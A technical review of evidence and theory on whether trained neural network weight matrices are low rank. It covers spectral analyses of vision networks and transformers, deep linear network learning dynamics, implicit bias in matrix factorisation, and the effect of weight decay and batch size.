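If a power law with exponent α held for a whole spectrum, the top fraction p of the directions would hold a share p^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the squared Frobenius norm. For α = 2.25, the top tenth would hold 63%, twice the 31% of a random square matrix. For α = 3.54, it would hold 25%, about the same as a random matrix of that shape. These figures are rough because the fits cover only the upper part of each spectrum. Even with the heavier tail, at α = 2.25, the matrix would be far from low rank, since truncating it to a tenth of full rank would leave a Frobenius error of about 61% of its norm.

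Martin and Mahoney found that nearly all the trained matrices had full rank in the strict sense. Among 24 fully connected layers from ImageNet networks, six had singular values near zero, ranging from a single value to 15% of the spectrum. They warn that a well-trained layer may have no good low-rank approximation. Yet Denton and colleagues had already cut a 4,096 × 4,096 layer to less than a tenth of full rank with almost no loss of accuracy after fine-tuning. Evidently, a network can still classify well after a matrix loses much of its squared Frobenius norm.

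The power law itself is doubtful. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) obtained the same exponents for AlexNet, but when they tested whether a power law fitted, they rejected it for six of eight spectra, including five of the six from fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. The exponent is still a convenient summary of how much the large singular values dominate.

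### Which singular values carry learned information

A spectrum can depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law for many reasons, so Thamm and colleagues also used tests that don't depend on its overall shape. One test looks at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, the values repel each other. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1, a gap g has a density of approximately

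P(g) = (πg/2) exp(−πg²/4)

Under this formula, fewer than 1% of gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with almost 10% if the values fell independently of each other. The gaps were consistent with the formula in all 22 trained layers tested, which came from fully connected networks, a small convolutional network, AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

The other test checks whether the entries of each singular vector follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the number of entries, as they would in a random matrix. In the fully connected networks, AlexNet, and VGG-19, most vectors did, but not those with the largest singular values. Thamm and colleagues conclude that a trained matrix consists of a random bulk left over from the start of training and a low-rank part that holds what the network has learned.

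The tests can't establish that conclusion, because a direction that looks random may still matter. The paper acknowledges this with the example of a network that learns to copy another network whose weights are random, where even a perfect copy would pass every test for randomness.

One of their own experiments shows the same problem. They rescaled a network's outputs so that its weights hardly moved during training, and it reached 50.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.2% for a normally trained network. Its second layer looked random throughout, but restoring that layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something that the tests did not detect. They could detect it only by analysing the change in the weights, where the vectors with the largest singular values again failed the test for randomness.

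The singular vectors with the smallest singular values also failed the test for randomness in a convolution layer of the small network and in a fully connected network whose weights moved unusually far during training. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) cites a later study of transformers by the same three researchers, *Small singular values matter*.

### Vision transformers: weights and features

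Kumar (2022), in *Vision Transformer Compression with Structured Pruning and Low Rank Approximation*, trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and wrote that his experiments confirmed that weight matrices need not be low rank. He also trained a version in which the query, key and value matrices received their input through a shared projection to a quarter of the full width. With 24% fewer weights, it reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary network. Like the earlier experiments with factorised layers, this shows only that a network can work fairly well when its design imposes low rank, not whether weights trained without that constraint are low rank.

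Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, measured the weights and features of DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as the base-size vision transformer but a different training recipe. They ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the network. In each of its 12 blocks, they counted the directions needed to hold 90% of the energy in the weights, inputs and outputs of the layer that computes queries, keys and values, and of the first fully connected layer. The outputs needed a smaller share of directions than the inputs or the weights. Yu and Wu describe the weights as almost full rank and the features as low rank.

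Part of this contrast may come from the shapes of the layers. The query-key-value layer turns 768 inputs into 2,304 outputs, so its outputs can vary in at most 768 directions, a third of the total. The fully connected layer has 3,072 outputs, so its limit is a quarter. If the reported shares are relative to the number of outputs, they would be low even if the weights and inputs both had full rank. The compression results are better evidence. Yu and Wu projected layers onto the main directions of their outputs, fine-tuned on 2,000 unlabelled images, and removed a third of DeiT-B's weights with a 0.23% loss in accuracy.

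Low-rank features make low-rank weights possible but don't guarantee them. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, point out that if the inputs to a layer with weight matrix W span r dimensions, some matrix of rank at most r gives exactly the same outputs. One such matrix is WP, where P projects the inputs onto those r dimensions.

In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to many architectures. They first counted the singular values needed to hold 99.99% of each matrix's squared size. The count was 94% of full rank for ViT-B/16, the base-size vision transformer with 16 × 16 patches, and 99% for the ResNets. A random square matrix would score 95% by the same rule, so these figures provide almost no information about the effect of training.

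They then projected each weight matrix onto the main directions of the layer's inputs and outputs, and searched for the smallest number of directions that kept the loss of accuracy within 0.1% per projection. They call this number the utilised rank.

| Network, trained on ImageNet unless stated | Rank of weights | Utilised rank | Weights left after factorising | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
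| ViT-B/16 | 94% | 35% | 48% | −0.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 81% | 20% | 25% | 0.0 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 98% | 86% | 99% | −0.3 |
| DeiT-Base | 98% | 49% | 64% | −0.5 |
| Swin-Small | 98% | 60% | 81% | +0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 99% | 60% | 83% | −0.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 99% | 47% | 66% | −1.0 |
| VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 | 99% | 32% | 11% | +0.9 |
| VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 | 99% | 51% | 38% | +1.6 |

The ranks are averages over layers, and the accuracies were measured after fine-tuning. Utilised rank depends on the images and the tolerance as well as the weights. For ViT-B/16, it was 58% with a tolerance of 0.01% per projection and 22% with 0.5%.

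Utilised rank also depends on training. ViT-B/16 and DeiT-Base have the same architecture, but their utilised ranks were 35% and 49%. Garg and colleagues also measured a ViT-B/16 that was first trained on a different, weakly labelled set of images. Its utilised rank was 69% when its weights were frozen and only a new label layer was trained on ImageNet. It was 57% in a version with all its weights fine-tuned on ImageNet. Features meant for many tasks apparently occupy more directions than features for ImageNet alone.

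### Products of matrices within an attention head

A vision transformer splits its attention into parallel heads. The base-size model has 12 in each block, and each head has its own 768 × 64 query, key and value matrices, plus a 64 × 768 slice of the output matrix. The attention scores depend on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through their 768 × 768 product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. The value matrix and the output slice also act as a product.

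In *COMCAT*, Xiao, Yin and colleagues (2023) computed the singular values of DeiT-base's attention matrices and found that many of the matrices were not low rank, especially the value matrices and those in the higher layers. Factorising the product of the query and key matrices always required storing fewer numbers than factorising the two separately, when both approaches retained 90% of the sum of the singular values.

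Some of this advantage comes from the shapes of the matrices, which limit the product to rank 64 whatever the network has learned. Storing the factorised product at rank k takes 2 × 768 × k = 1,536k numbers, which saves space at any rank below 64. Factorising the two matrices separately takes 2 × (768 + 64) × k = 1,664k numbers, which saves space only up to rank 59. Multiplying two matrices also tends to spread out their singular values, even when both are random. A comparison with random heads would show how much of the difference comes from training.

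The products are still useful for compression. Xiao and colleagues factorised them in DeiT-small at four increasing levels of compression, without fine-tuning, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 79.8%, 76.1%, 63.6% and 11.5%. They report much lower accuracy when they factorised the individual matrices to the same sizes.

### Low-rank changes to full-rank weights

The plots that look most low rank show the change in the weights since the start of training. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tracks the singular values of this change during training, in the penultimate layer of a VGG network and a ViT-B, both trained on CIFAR-10. In each network, a small portion of the singular values grow while the others stay small and almost constant. The same happens in a deep linear network and a fully connected network trained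 on handwritten digits.

These plots leave out the initial weights. If W₀ is the initial matrix and the change has rank r, the singular values of the trained matrix W satisfy

σᵢ₊ᵣ(W₀) ≤ σᵢ(W) ≤ σᵢ₋ᵣ(W₀)

wherever these positions exist. With r = 20 in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the 2,048th singular value after training must lie between the 2,068th and the 2,028th before training. At most 20 singular values can rise above the initial maximum, and the rest of the spectrum hardly moves. This is the pattern of bulk and outliers that Martin and Mahoney saw in small networks. The argument assumes negligible weight decay, which shrinks W₀ itself and so adds a full-rank change.

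The low-rank change may also be partly due to the small number of classes. Xu, Yaras and colleagues had found that the change stays mostly within 2K dimensions for K classes, which is 20 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 2K is 2,000, more than the 768 dimensions of a token in ViT-B, so the same rule would not limit the rank. The change is also not low-rank in every network. Xu (2025) found in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* that even the change in each matrix was effectively full rank in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

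### Which layers compress well

The large fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG, with power-law exponents mostly close to 2, are the best candidates for plain truncation. The final classification layers of ResNets and DenseNets have exponents around 3.5 and are much less suited to it.

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues found the highest utilisation around the fourth to sixth layers. Later layers needed only a small fraction of their directions, in one case 23 out of 512. VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 shrank to similar sizes, so most of the extra weights in the deeper networks were unnecessary for this task. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, utilisation was 10 to 20 points higher.

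Transformers seem to follow the opposite pattern, with early layers easier to truncate than late ones. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) suggests that nonlinearities, normalisation and the addition of each block's output to its input cause this by gradually raising the rank of the features from layer to layer. Its main evidence comes from time-series models, but the attention matrices that Xiao and colleagues measured in DeiT-base fit the same pattern.

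Layers within the same block differ too. In *Memory-Efficient Vision Transformers*, Azizi, Nazemi and Pedram (2024) reduced the rank of one block or one type of layer at a time in DeiT-B and found that the accuracy loss depended strongly on the choice.

Larger DeiT and ResNet models used a smaller share of their available rank. The share fell from 86% in DeiT-Tiny to 74% in DeiT-Small and 49% in DeiT-Base, and factorising saved 1%, 11% and 36% of their weights, respectively. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to local windows, did not follow this trend consistently. The Tiny version used 65% of its available rank and the much larger Base version used 66%, although Garg and colleagues applied a stricter tolerance to Base.

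## Explanations from depth and the order in which directions are learned (2013 to 2026)

The oldest explanation for low-rank weights comes from deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. The layers multiply together into one matrix, W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁, so the network can compute only what a single linear layer can and would make a poor image classifier. But splitting W into factors changes how gradient descent updates it, and for some starting weights researchers can solve for W throughout training.

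### Two layers

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training dynamics of a two-layer linear network trained on squared error. It assumes whitened inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs. With enough hidden units, the product of the two trained weight matrices, W, equals this correlation matrix, but with only k hidden units, W ends at its rank-k truncation.

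Each singular value s of the correlation matrix is the target strength for one direction of W. Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights whose singular directions already match the target's, so that the directions don't interfere with each other. Each direction then comes down to two numbers, a in the first layer and b in the second. Their product σ = ab is the direction's current strength, and its share of the loss is ½(s − ab)². If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion (gradient flow), the two numbers change at the rates

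ȧ = b(s − ab) and ḃ = a(s − ab)

where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Since aȧ = bḃ, the difference a² − b² never changes, and two numbers that start equal stay equal. The product changes at the rate ȧb + aḃ = (a² + b²)(s − σ), and with a = b this becomes

σ̇ = 2σ(s − σ)

A small σ grows exponentially at the rate 2s and levels off as it approaches s. The time it takes to get from σ₀ to half its target is

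t = ln((s − σ₀)/σ₀) / 2s

Suppose two directions start at σ₀ = 0.01 and have target strengths of 10 and 1. The strong one reaches half its target at time 0.35 and the weak one at time 2.3, which is about 350 and 2,300 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. At time 1, the singular values are 10.0 and 0.07, so if training stops then, the network is nearly rank one, with an effective rank of 1.04.

In a single layer, the equation is σ̇ = s − σ, and both directions reach half their targets at about time 0.7, so the delay comes entirely from the factor of σ that the second layer adds.

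If training continues, however, the weak direction also reaches its target, and W ends up with singular values of 10 and 1, as a single layer would. In this model, low rank is temporary unless the target itself has low rank.

Saxe and colleagues found that their solution reasonably matched simulated networks that started from small random weights, without the special alignment. They got similar curves from a network with tanh, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity. The task had only 32 input patterns, and they warned that the agreement for tanh probably depends on the task. A tanh network is almost linear while its weights are small, but they did not expect the solution to stay accurate once the weights have grown.

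### More layers

Saxe and colleagues also worked out the growth law for deeper networks. If a direction starts with the same strength in each of N layers, its overall strength grows at the rate

σ̇ = Nσ^(2−2/N) · (s − σ)

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended this law to other smooth losses and to singular directions that turn during training. They started from an earlier result on how the product W moves when gradient flow acts on its N factors:

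Ẇ = −Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((j−1)/N) G (WᵀW)^((N−j)/N)

where j runs from 1 to N and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The speed of one singular value is uᵀẆv, where u and v are its output and input directions. Because u and v are eigenvectors of WWᵀ and WᵀW with eigenvalue σ², the jth term contributes σ^(2(j−1)/N) × σ^(2(N−j)/N), which is σ^(2−2/N) for every j. Adding up the N equal terms gives

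σ̇ = Nσ^(2−2/N) · (−uᵀGv)

The last factor is how fast the loss falls as σ grows. For the squared error above, it is s − σ, which gives back the earlier law. With more layers the exponent rises from 1 towards 2, so small singular values move even more slowly compared with large ones. For the same two directions, starting at 0.01, the law gives these times:

| Number of layers | Time to half of target 10 | Time to half of target 1 | Ratio |
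|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.30 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 3.77 | 8.9 |

The law requires balanced starting weights, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for every pair of neighbouring layers. Layers that start as the same multiple of the identity matrix are exactly balanced, and layers that start with small random weights are approximately balanced because both sides of the equation are close to zero.

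The law describes the product of the layers, but compression methods truncate each layer separately. In a balanced network of N layers, each layer's singular values are the Nth roots of the product's. The two-layer network at time 1 has singular values of 10.0 and 0.07 in the product but 3.16 and 0.26 in each layer, so each layer has an effective rank of 1.31, compared with 1.04 for the product. Adding layers makes the product's singular values more unequal but spreads that inequality across more layers.

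Balance also limits the rank of the layers in a classifier. With K classes, the last matrix has K rows and therefore a rank of at most K. The balance condition gives neighbouring layers equal rank, so every matrix has a rank of at most K, whatever the order of learning. In a balanced linear network with ten classes, a 4,096 × 4,096 hidden layer would have at most ten nonzero singular values. Real networks start from random matrices of full rank, so this limit can apply only approximately, even when the starting weights are very small.

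### Which solution gradient descent reaches

If the data determine W completely, the order of learning affects only the path training takes to W, but when many matrices fit the data equally well, the order can also affect the final result. Researchers usually study the second case by reconstructing a matrix from a few of its entries or from a few weighted sums of its entries.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, reconstructed symmetric 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 weighted sums of their entries. A symmetric 50 × 50 matrix has 1,275 free entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the sums. They wrote each matrix as UUᵀ, where U is a full 50 × 50 matrix, which places no limit on the rank. Gradient descent on U, starting near zero and taking small steps, still reconstructed the original well. Gradient descent on the matrix itself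 also fitted the sums but gave a poor reconstruction.

The solutions also had small nuclear norms. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the starting weights and the steps shrink to zero, gradient descent on the factors reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. That would make factorisation equivalent to the penalty that Alvarez and Salzmann added on purpose. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture only for matrices of measurement weights that commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result. Such matrices share their eigenvectors, so the problem splits into separate equations for single numbers.

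Arora and colleagues found that the same proof works for three or more layers. In their experiments, however, adding layers changed the results, which should not happen if the nuclear norm were the whole explanation. They used networks with two, three and four layers to fill in 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from randomly chosen entries. With many entries, every network found the original matrix, which was also the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, so these tests could not show which explanation was right. With fewer entries, the networks' solutions had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, but they had a lower effective rank and were closer to the original matrix. Three layers did better than two.

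*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) refuted the conjecture with a 4 × 4 example. The known entries of a symmetric matrix are 1 in position (1, 3) and 100 in positions (1, 4) and (2, 3), along with their mirror images. A matrix of rank 2 fits them with a nuclear norm of 400. The rank-1 matrix xxᵀ with x = (1, 100, 1, 100) also fits them, with a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from infinitesimal starting weights reaches the rank-1 matrix despite its larger norm.

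Their own explanation is that gradient descent with two factors is a greedy search over ranks. Near zero, the gradient with respect to the product is almost constant, so each direction grows exponentially and the fastest one soon dominates. The product then behaves like a rank-1 matrix and moves towards the best fit it can reach at rank 1. If this fits all the data, training stops there. Otherwise the product has reached a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. The tiny remaining component along the steepest of these directions then grows exponentially, and the search continues at rank 2.

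Li and colleagues proved the first stage under mild conditions and the later ones under more technical assumptions. They tested the account on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known. As they reduced the starting weights, the path of gradient descent came closer to that of an algorithm that explicitly raises the rank by one at each stage. Their proofs assume gradient flow, but *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2022) treats steps of finite size and proves that reconstructing a matrix of rank R takes R escapes from saddle points.

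A still simpler example separates low rank from every norm at once. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, consider a 2 × 2 matrix with one unknown entry, w:

| | |
|---|---|
| w | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

The matrix has determinant −1 for every w, so its exact rank is always 2. At w = 0, both singular values are 1, the nuclear norm is at its minimum of 2, and the effective rank is 2. At w = 10, the singular values are 10.1 and 0.1, the nuclear norm is 10.2, and the effective rank is 1.06. Minimising any norm keeps w bounded, while lowering the effective rank towards 1 requires w to grow without limit.

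With two or more layers, gradient flow sends w to infinity from at least half of all random starts. This happens because, under the growth law, a singular value slows down as it shrinks and never reaches zero, so the determinant of the product can't change sign during training. If the determinant starts out positive, the network can approach an exact solution but never reach one, because all exact solutions have a determinant of −1. Suppose that the lower right entry has fallen to a small value ε and the two entries of 1 are nearly correct. The determinant is then about wε − 1, which is positive only if w is greater than about 1/ε, so w has to grow as the fit improves.

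These examples rule out norms as a general explanation, at least for linear networks. They don't show that gradient descent always finds the lowest possible rank. The greedy account doesn't imply this either, because choosing the best option at each step can miss the best overall solution.

### The size of the starting weights

The greedy account requires starting weights small enough that one direction finishes growing before the next becomes noticeable. Li and colleagues proved that this condition is much easier to meet with three or more layers, and the growth law shows why. If the target strengths are 1 and 0.5 and the product starts at α in both directions, then by the time the stronger direction has grown large, the weaker one has reached about √α with two layers but only about 8α with three. For α = 0.0001, these are 0.01 and 0.0008. Similarly, in experiments by Arora and colleagues,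 smaller starting weights changed the results for two layers but not for three.

The starting weights also determine what happens to directions that the task doesn't need. With a target of zero, the two-layer equation becomes σ̇ = −2σ², with solution σ₀/(1 + 2σ₀t). A direction that starts at 0.01 is still at 0.0096 when the weaker direction in the earlier example reaches half its target. Training hardly shrinks such directions, so their small final size is due to their small starting size. After a standard random start, they would stay much larger unless something else, such as weight decay, removed them.

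Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) describe the same dependence for ReLU networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. In what they call the rich regime, the weights move far enough from their starting values to form new features, and the trained weights have low rank. In the lazy regime, the weights hardly move. Of two common ways to set random starting weights in a network with one hidden layer, Xavier initialisation roughly gives the rich regime and Kaiming initialisation roughly gives the lazy one.

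They also proved an extreme case for infinitely wide networks in the rich regime, with two classes and input features that are independent within each class. If only one feature can separate the classes with a linear boundary, and training converges, every active hidden unit ends up depending only on that feature. The first weight matrix then has rank 1, even if other features could separate the classes perfectly with a nonlinear boundary. The proof requires further technical conditions, but it shows that nonlinear networks can also have a strong bias toward few directions.

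### Low-rank features before any training

Depth can also lower the rank of a network's features without gradient descent. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) compared features before and after training. According to Xu and colleagues, Huh's group found that deeper networks typically have lower-rank features in the next-to-last layer. Morwani and colleagues say the low rank is already present in untrained networks, and note that Huh's group observed it on certain synthetic datasets.

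Saxe and colleagues computed the singular values of products of 1,000 × 1,000 random matrices with independent Gaussian entries. As they multiplied more matrices together, most of the product's singular values became extremely small, while a few became very large. The output of a deep random linear network therefore varies mostly in a few directions. But each factor is still an ordinary random matrix, with an effective rank of about 81% of full rank, so this result is no reason to expect the separate layers to compress well.

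The effect also depends on the kind of random matrix. A product of random orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths, is orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1 at any depth. Huh and colleagues' result is therefore mainly evidence about features, and part of it may reflect the usual choice of starting weights. They also tracked the singular values of the weights during training, but only briefly.

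### Networks with smooth nonlinearities

According to Balzano and colleagues, the mathematical theory of how low rank emerges during training is almost entirely limited to deep linear networks. One of the few results for other networks is the bound that Xu and colleagues proved for two-layer networks.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are whitened, that the number of classes K is less than half the input dimension, and that only the first layer is trained, using full-batch gradient descent on squared error. The hidden layer must be at least as wide as the input, and its initial weight matrix must have orthogonal columns of the same small length ε. The nonlinearity must map zero to zero and have bounded first and second derivatives.

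A program can compute the relevant directions before training, from the starting weights and the first gradient. In these coordinates, the weight matrix splits into a main block that covers 2K input directions and three other blocks. The theorem bounds how much the other three blocks can change in one step. The bound is small when the (K+1)th singular value of the gradient is small and the gradient's top K directions have not turned far from where they began. To bound the total change over thousands of steps, Xu and colleagues also assume that the gradient shrinks steadily, which they observed in experiments but did not prove.

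A smooth activation function is nearly linear close to zero, so a network with small weights starts out almost linear, and all but K of the gradient's singular values are at most proportional to ε. ReLU has a kink at zero that looks the same at every scale, so shrinking the weights doesn't make the network any more linear. Xu and colleagues prove that the bound on the gradient can fail for activations that aren't smooth. When it fails, even one gradient step can move the weights substantially in the other directions.

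They tested the theorem on artificial data with 64 input dimensions and four classes, and the main block accounted for almost all of the squared change in the weights. They then relaxed several assumptions by training four-layer networks on unwhitened data with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The main block still accounted for most of the change with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, but its share was smaller with the optimisers Adam and Muon. The proof therefore seems to depend more on whitening, squared error, a frozen second layer and plain gradient descent than the pattern does. However, all these networks started from scaled orthogonal matrices, so the tests don't show what happens with ordinary random initial weights.

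Xu and colleagues also tested whether the other directions matter for accuracy. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, they compared a four-layer network of width 784 with a version whose hidden layers work in only 2K = 20 dimensions, which reduces the number of weights from about 1.85 million to 40,400. When they started the small network in the directions computed from the first gradient, its accuracy stayed almost identical to the full network's throughout training. With 20 random starting directions, it got stuck at a much worse solution. The small network could still adjust its directions during training, so the result shows the value of a good starting subspace but does not prove that the directions must stay fixed.

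Their closest test to a standard image classifier used a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They reduced only the three fully connected layers to 20 dimensions, and started the convolution layers from weights trained on ImageNet. When they trained the whole network, the reduced version came close to the full version's accuracy but needed noticeably more passes through the data. When they froze the convolution layers, it fell about 5 to 10 percentage points short, and doubling the width to 40 dimensions closed much of the gap. With random starting directions, it never did better than guessing.

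That VGG-16 network also used smooth activation functions instead of ReLU in its fully connected layers. For ReLU networks, the remaining evidence concerns the order in which directions are learned rather than a fixed subspace. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis tracked the singular values and vectors of the weights in several kinds of practical network, including VGG image classifiers, and reported that the top singular vectors settle earlier in training than the rest. This matches the order in linear networks, but the later directions may still grow large.

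## Explanations from weight decay and small batches (2022 to 2026)

Weight decay can lower the rank of a weight matrix only in combination with the gradient. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, explain how the two might combine. Each batch of images adds only a few directions to a weight matrix, and weight decay gradually erases the random starting weights and the directions added by earlier batches. This argument covers ReLU, convolution and attention, unlike the theories based on deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinearity. It also assumes nothing about the images or the starting weights.

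### One image, one direction

Take a fully connected layer with weight matrix W and input h, and let z = Wh. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through zᵢ, where it multiplies hⱼ. If the loss rises at the rate δᵢ as zᵢ rises, the gradient for this weight is δᵢhⱼ, and the gradient for the whole matrix is

G = δhᵀ

Every row of G is a multiple of h, so G has rank at most one. For example, if δ = (2, −1) and h = (1, 0, 3), the rows of G are (2, 0, 6) and (−1, 0, −3). The gradient for a batch of B images is the average of B such matrices, so it has rank at most B.

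A convolution layer applies the same weights at many positions, and each position adds a rank-one matrix to the gradient. With m positions, the gradient can have rank up to m for one image and up to mB for a batch of B images. This limit often has no effect. For example, a layer that covers 32 × 32 positions has m = 1,024, but a 64 × 576 weight matrix cannot have rank above 64 anyway. For most matrices in a vision transformer, m is the number of tokens.

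### How weight decay erases old updates

Galanti and colleagues write the learning rate as μ and add the penalty λ‖W‖² to the loss. Differentiating the square gives a factor of 2, so one training step is

Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2μλ)Wₜ − μGₜ

Writing out the last n steps of a run of T steps gives

W_T = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} − μ Σⱼ (1 − 2μλ)^(j−1) G_{T−j}

where j runs from 1 to n. The sum contains n batch gradients, so its rank is at most nmB. The other term holds everything that happened earlier, and it shrinks exponentially as n grows. Once n is large enough to make that term negligible, W_T is close to a matrix of rank nmB.

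Let ε be the error to allow, as a fraction of the norm of W. The shrinking factor falls to ε/2 after about log(2/ε)/(2μλ) steps, where log is the natural logarithm. Galanti and colleagues also assume that the norm of W barely changes from one step to the next late in training, so that W was at most twice as large n steps earlier. Their measurements on ResNet-18 and VGG-16 support this. For a long enough run, W then lies within ε of a matrix of rank

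mB · log(2/ε) / (2μλ)

The bound holds in any matrix norm and does not depend on the layer's width or the network's depth. A smaller batch, a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay lowers the bound, and without weight decay it is infinite.

### How large the bound is

At ordinary settings the bound is far larger than any real layer:

| Layer and settings | Bound at ε = 0.1 | Bound at ε = 0.3 |
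|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, B = 128, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 | 3.8 million | 2.4 million |
| The same with one image per batch | 30,000 | 19,000 |
| Convolution over 32 × 32 positions, B = 128 | 3.9 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Fully connected, B = 6, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.008 | 11,200 | 7,100 |

In the last row's test, Galanti and colleagues set out to show that the bound can be informative. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 10,000 units on CIFAR-10 and report that the bound is below the width for any ε of 0.3 or more. But the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that a random 10,000 × 10,000 matrix is within 30% of a matrix of rank about 5,300 in the Frobenius norm. A bound of 7,100 is therefore weaker than what the random starting weights already satisfy.

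The formula also assumes a constant learning rate, whereas Galanti and colleagues lowered theirs after 60, 100 and 200 passes through the data. A tenfold cut in the learning rate makes old updates fade ten times more slowly and multiplies the bound by ten.

The bound is so loose because it counts every gradient as a new direction. With the settings in the top row, n is about 30,000 steps, or 77 passes through CIFAR-10. Each image appears in the sum about 77 times and is counted as 77 separate directions, even if its gradient points the same way every time. If the actual rank is low, the main reason must be that different gradients resemble each other, which the argument doesn't cover.

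*The secret low rank bias of regularized SGD* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, acknowledges that trained layers need not be exactly low rank and that architecture and data also matter. It still uses the mechanism to explain why truncation after training works, which the numbers don't support for ordinary settings. The argument predicts whether the rank should rise or fall when the batch size, learning rate or decay changes, but not how low it should be.

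### The experiments

Galanti and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, VGG-16, several fully connected networks and a small vision transformer, changing one setting at a time. They reshaped the convolution kernels into matrices in the usual way, then counted the singular values larger than 0.001 times the largest one, or 0.04 times for VGG-16.

The lower threshold is strict, since about 99.9% of the singular values of a random square matrix exceed it. Dropping 500 values below it would cause a Frobenius error of at most about 2% of the largest singular value. A low count of singular values above the threshold is therefore good evidence that a matrix is close to low rank.

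The average rank across layers fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without decay, the batch size and learning rate had little effect. Stronger decay also lowered the rank in a fully connected network trained with momentum, which averages gradients over many steps. Higher learning rates also lowered the rank in ResNet-18 when it was trained on handwritten digits, clothing images and photographed house numbers.

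Some of the settings were unusual. The test of weight decay on ResNet-18 started from a learning rate of 1.5, and two of the batch-size tests used λ = 0.006, twelve times the common value of 0.0005. But smaller batches and higher learning rates also lowered the rank at λ = 0.0005.

The batch-size tests have a more serious weakness. Every ResNet-18 made the same number of passes through the data, so networks with smaller batches took more steps, and weight decay acts at every step. In one test, μ was 0.01 and λ was 0.0004. With batches of 16, 60 passes take 187,500 steps, and decay shrinks the starting weights to 22% of their original size. With batches of 128, 60 passes take about 23,400 steps, and decay shrinks them only to 83%. The smaller-batch networks could therefore have lower rank because decay removed more of their random starting weights, rather than because each update had lower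 rank. Training for equal numbers of steps would help separate the two explanations.

Plots of individual layers also suggest that batch size doesn't change how many directions dominate. The singular values split into large ones and small ones, and the number of each was generally the same for every batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller, which pushed more of the small ones below the threshold.

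Among ResNet-18 networks that fitted all the training images, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy. In the published version, *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) call the effect on test performance "noticeable, yet marginal".

### ReLU networks without weight decay

*Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) shows that gradient flow doesn't always favour low rank in a ReLU network, even from small starting weights. The example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on two points that are at an angle between 90° and 180° and have linearly independent target outputs. The network can fit these points with a first weight matrix of rank one, but if gradient flow fits them exactly, that matrix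 always ends at rank two.

In a rank-one solution, the weights of the two hidden units must point in exactly opposite directions, so that each unit responds to only one training point. But a unit that responds only to x₁ receives gradients only along x₁, and likewise for x₂. Units that start with small weights therefore end up pointing roughly towards the two points, which are less than 180° apart.

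Timor and colleagues also prove that the solution is not close to rank one with a probability that depends on the angle and is at least 22% at 120°. In a simulation with 288 random starts, 79 runs fitted the data, and all 79 had stable ranks well above 1. This contrasts with the greedy search for low rank in linear networks.

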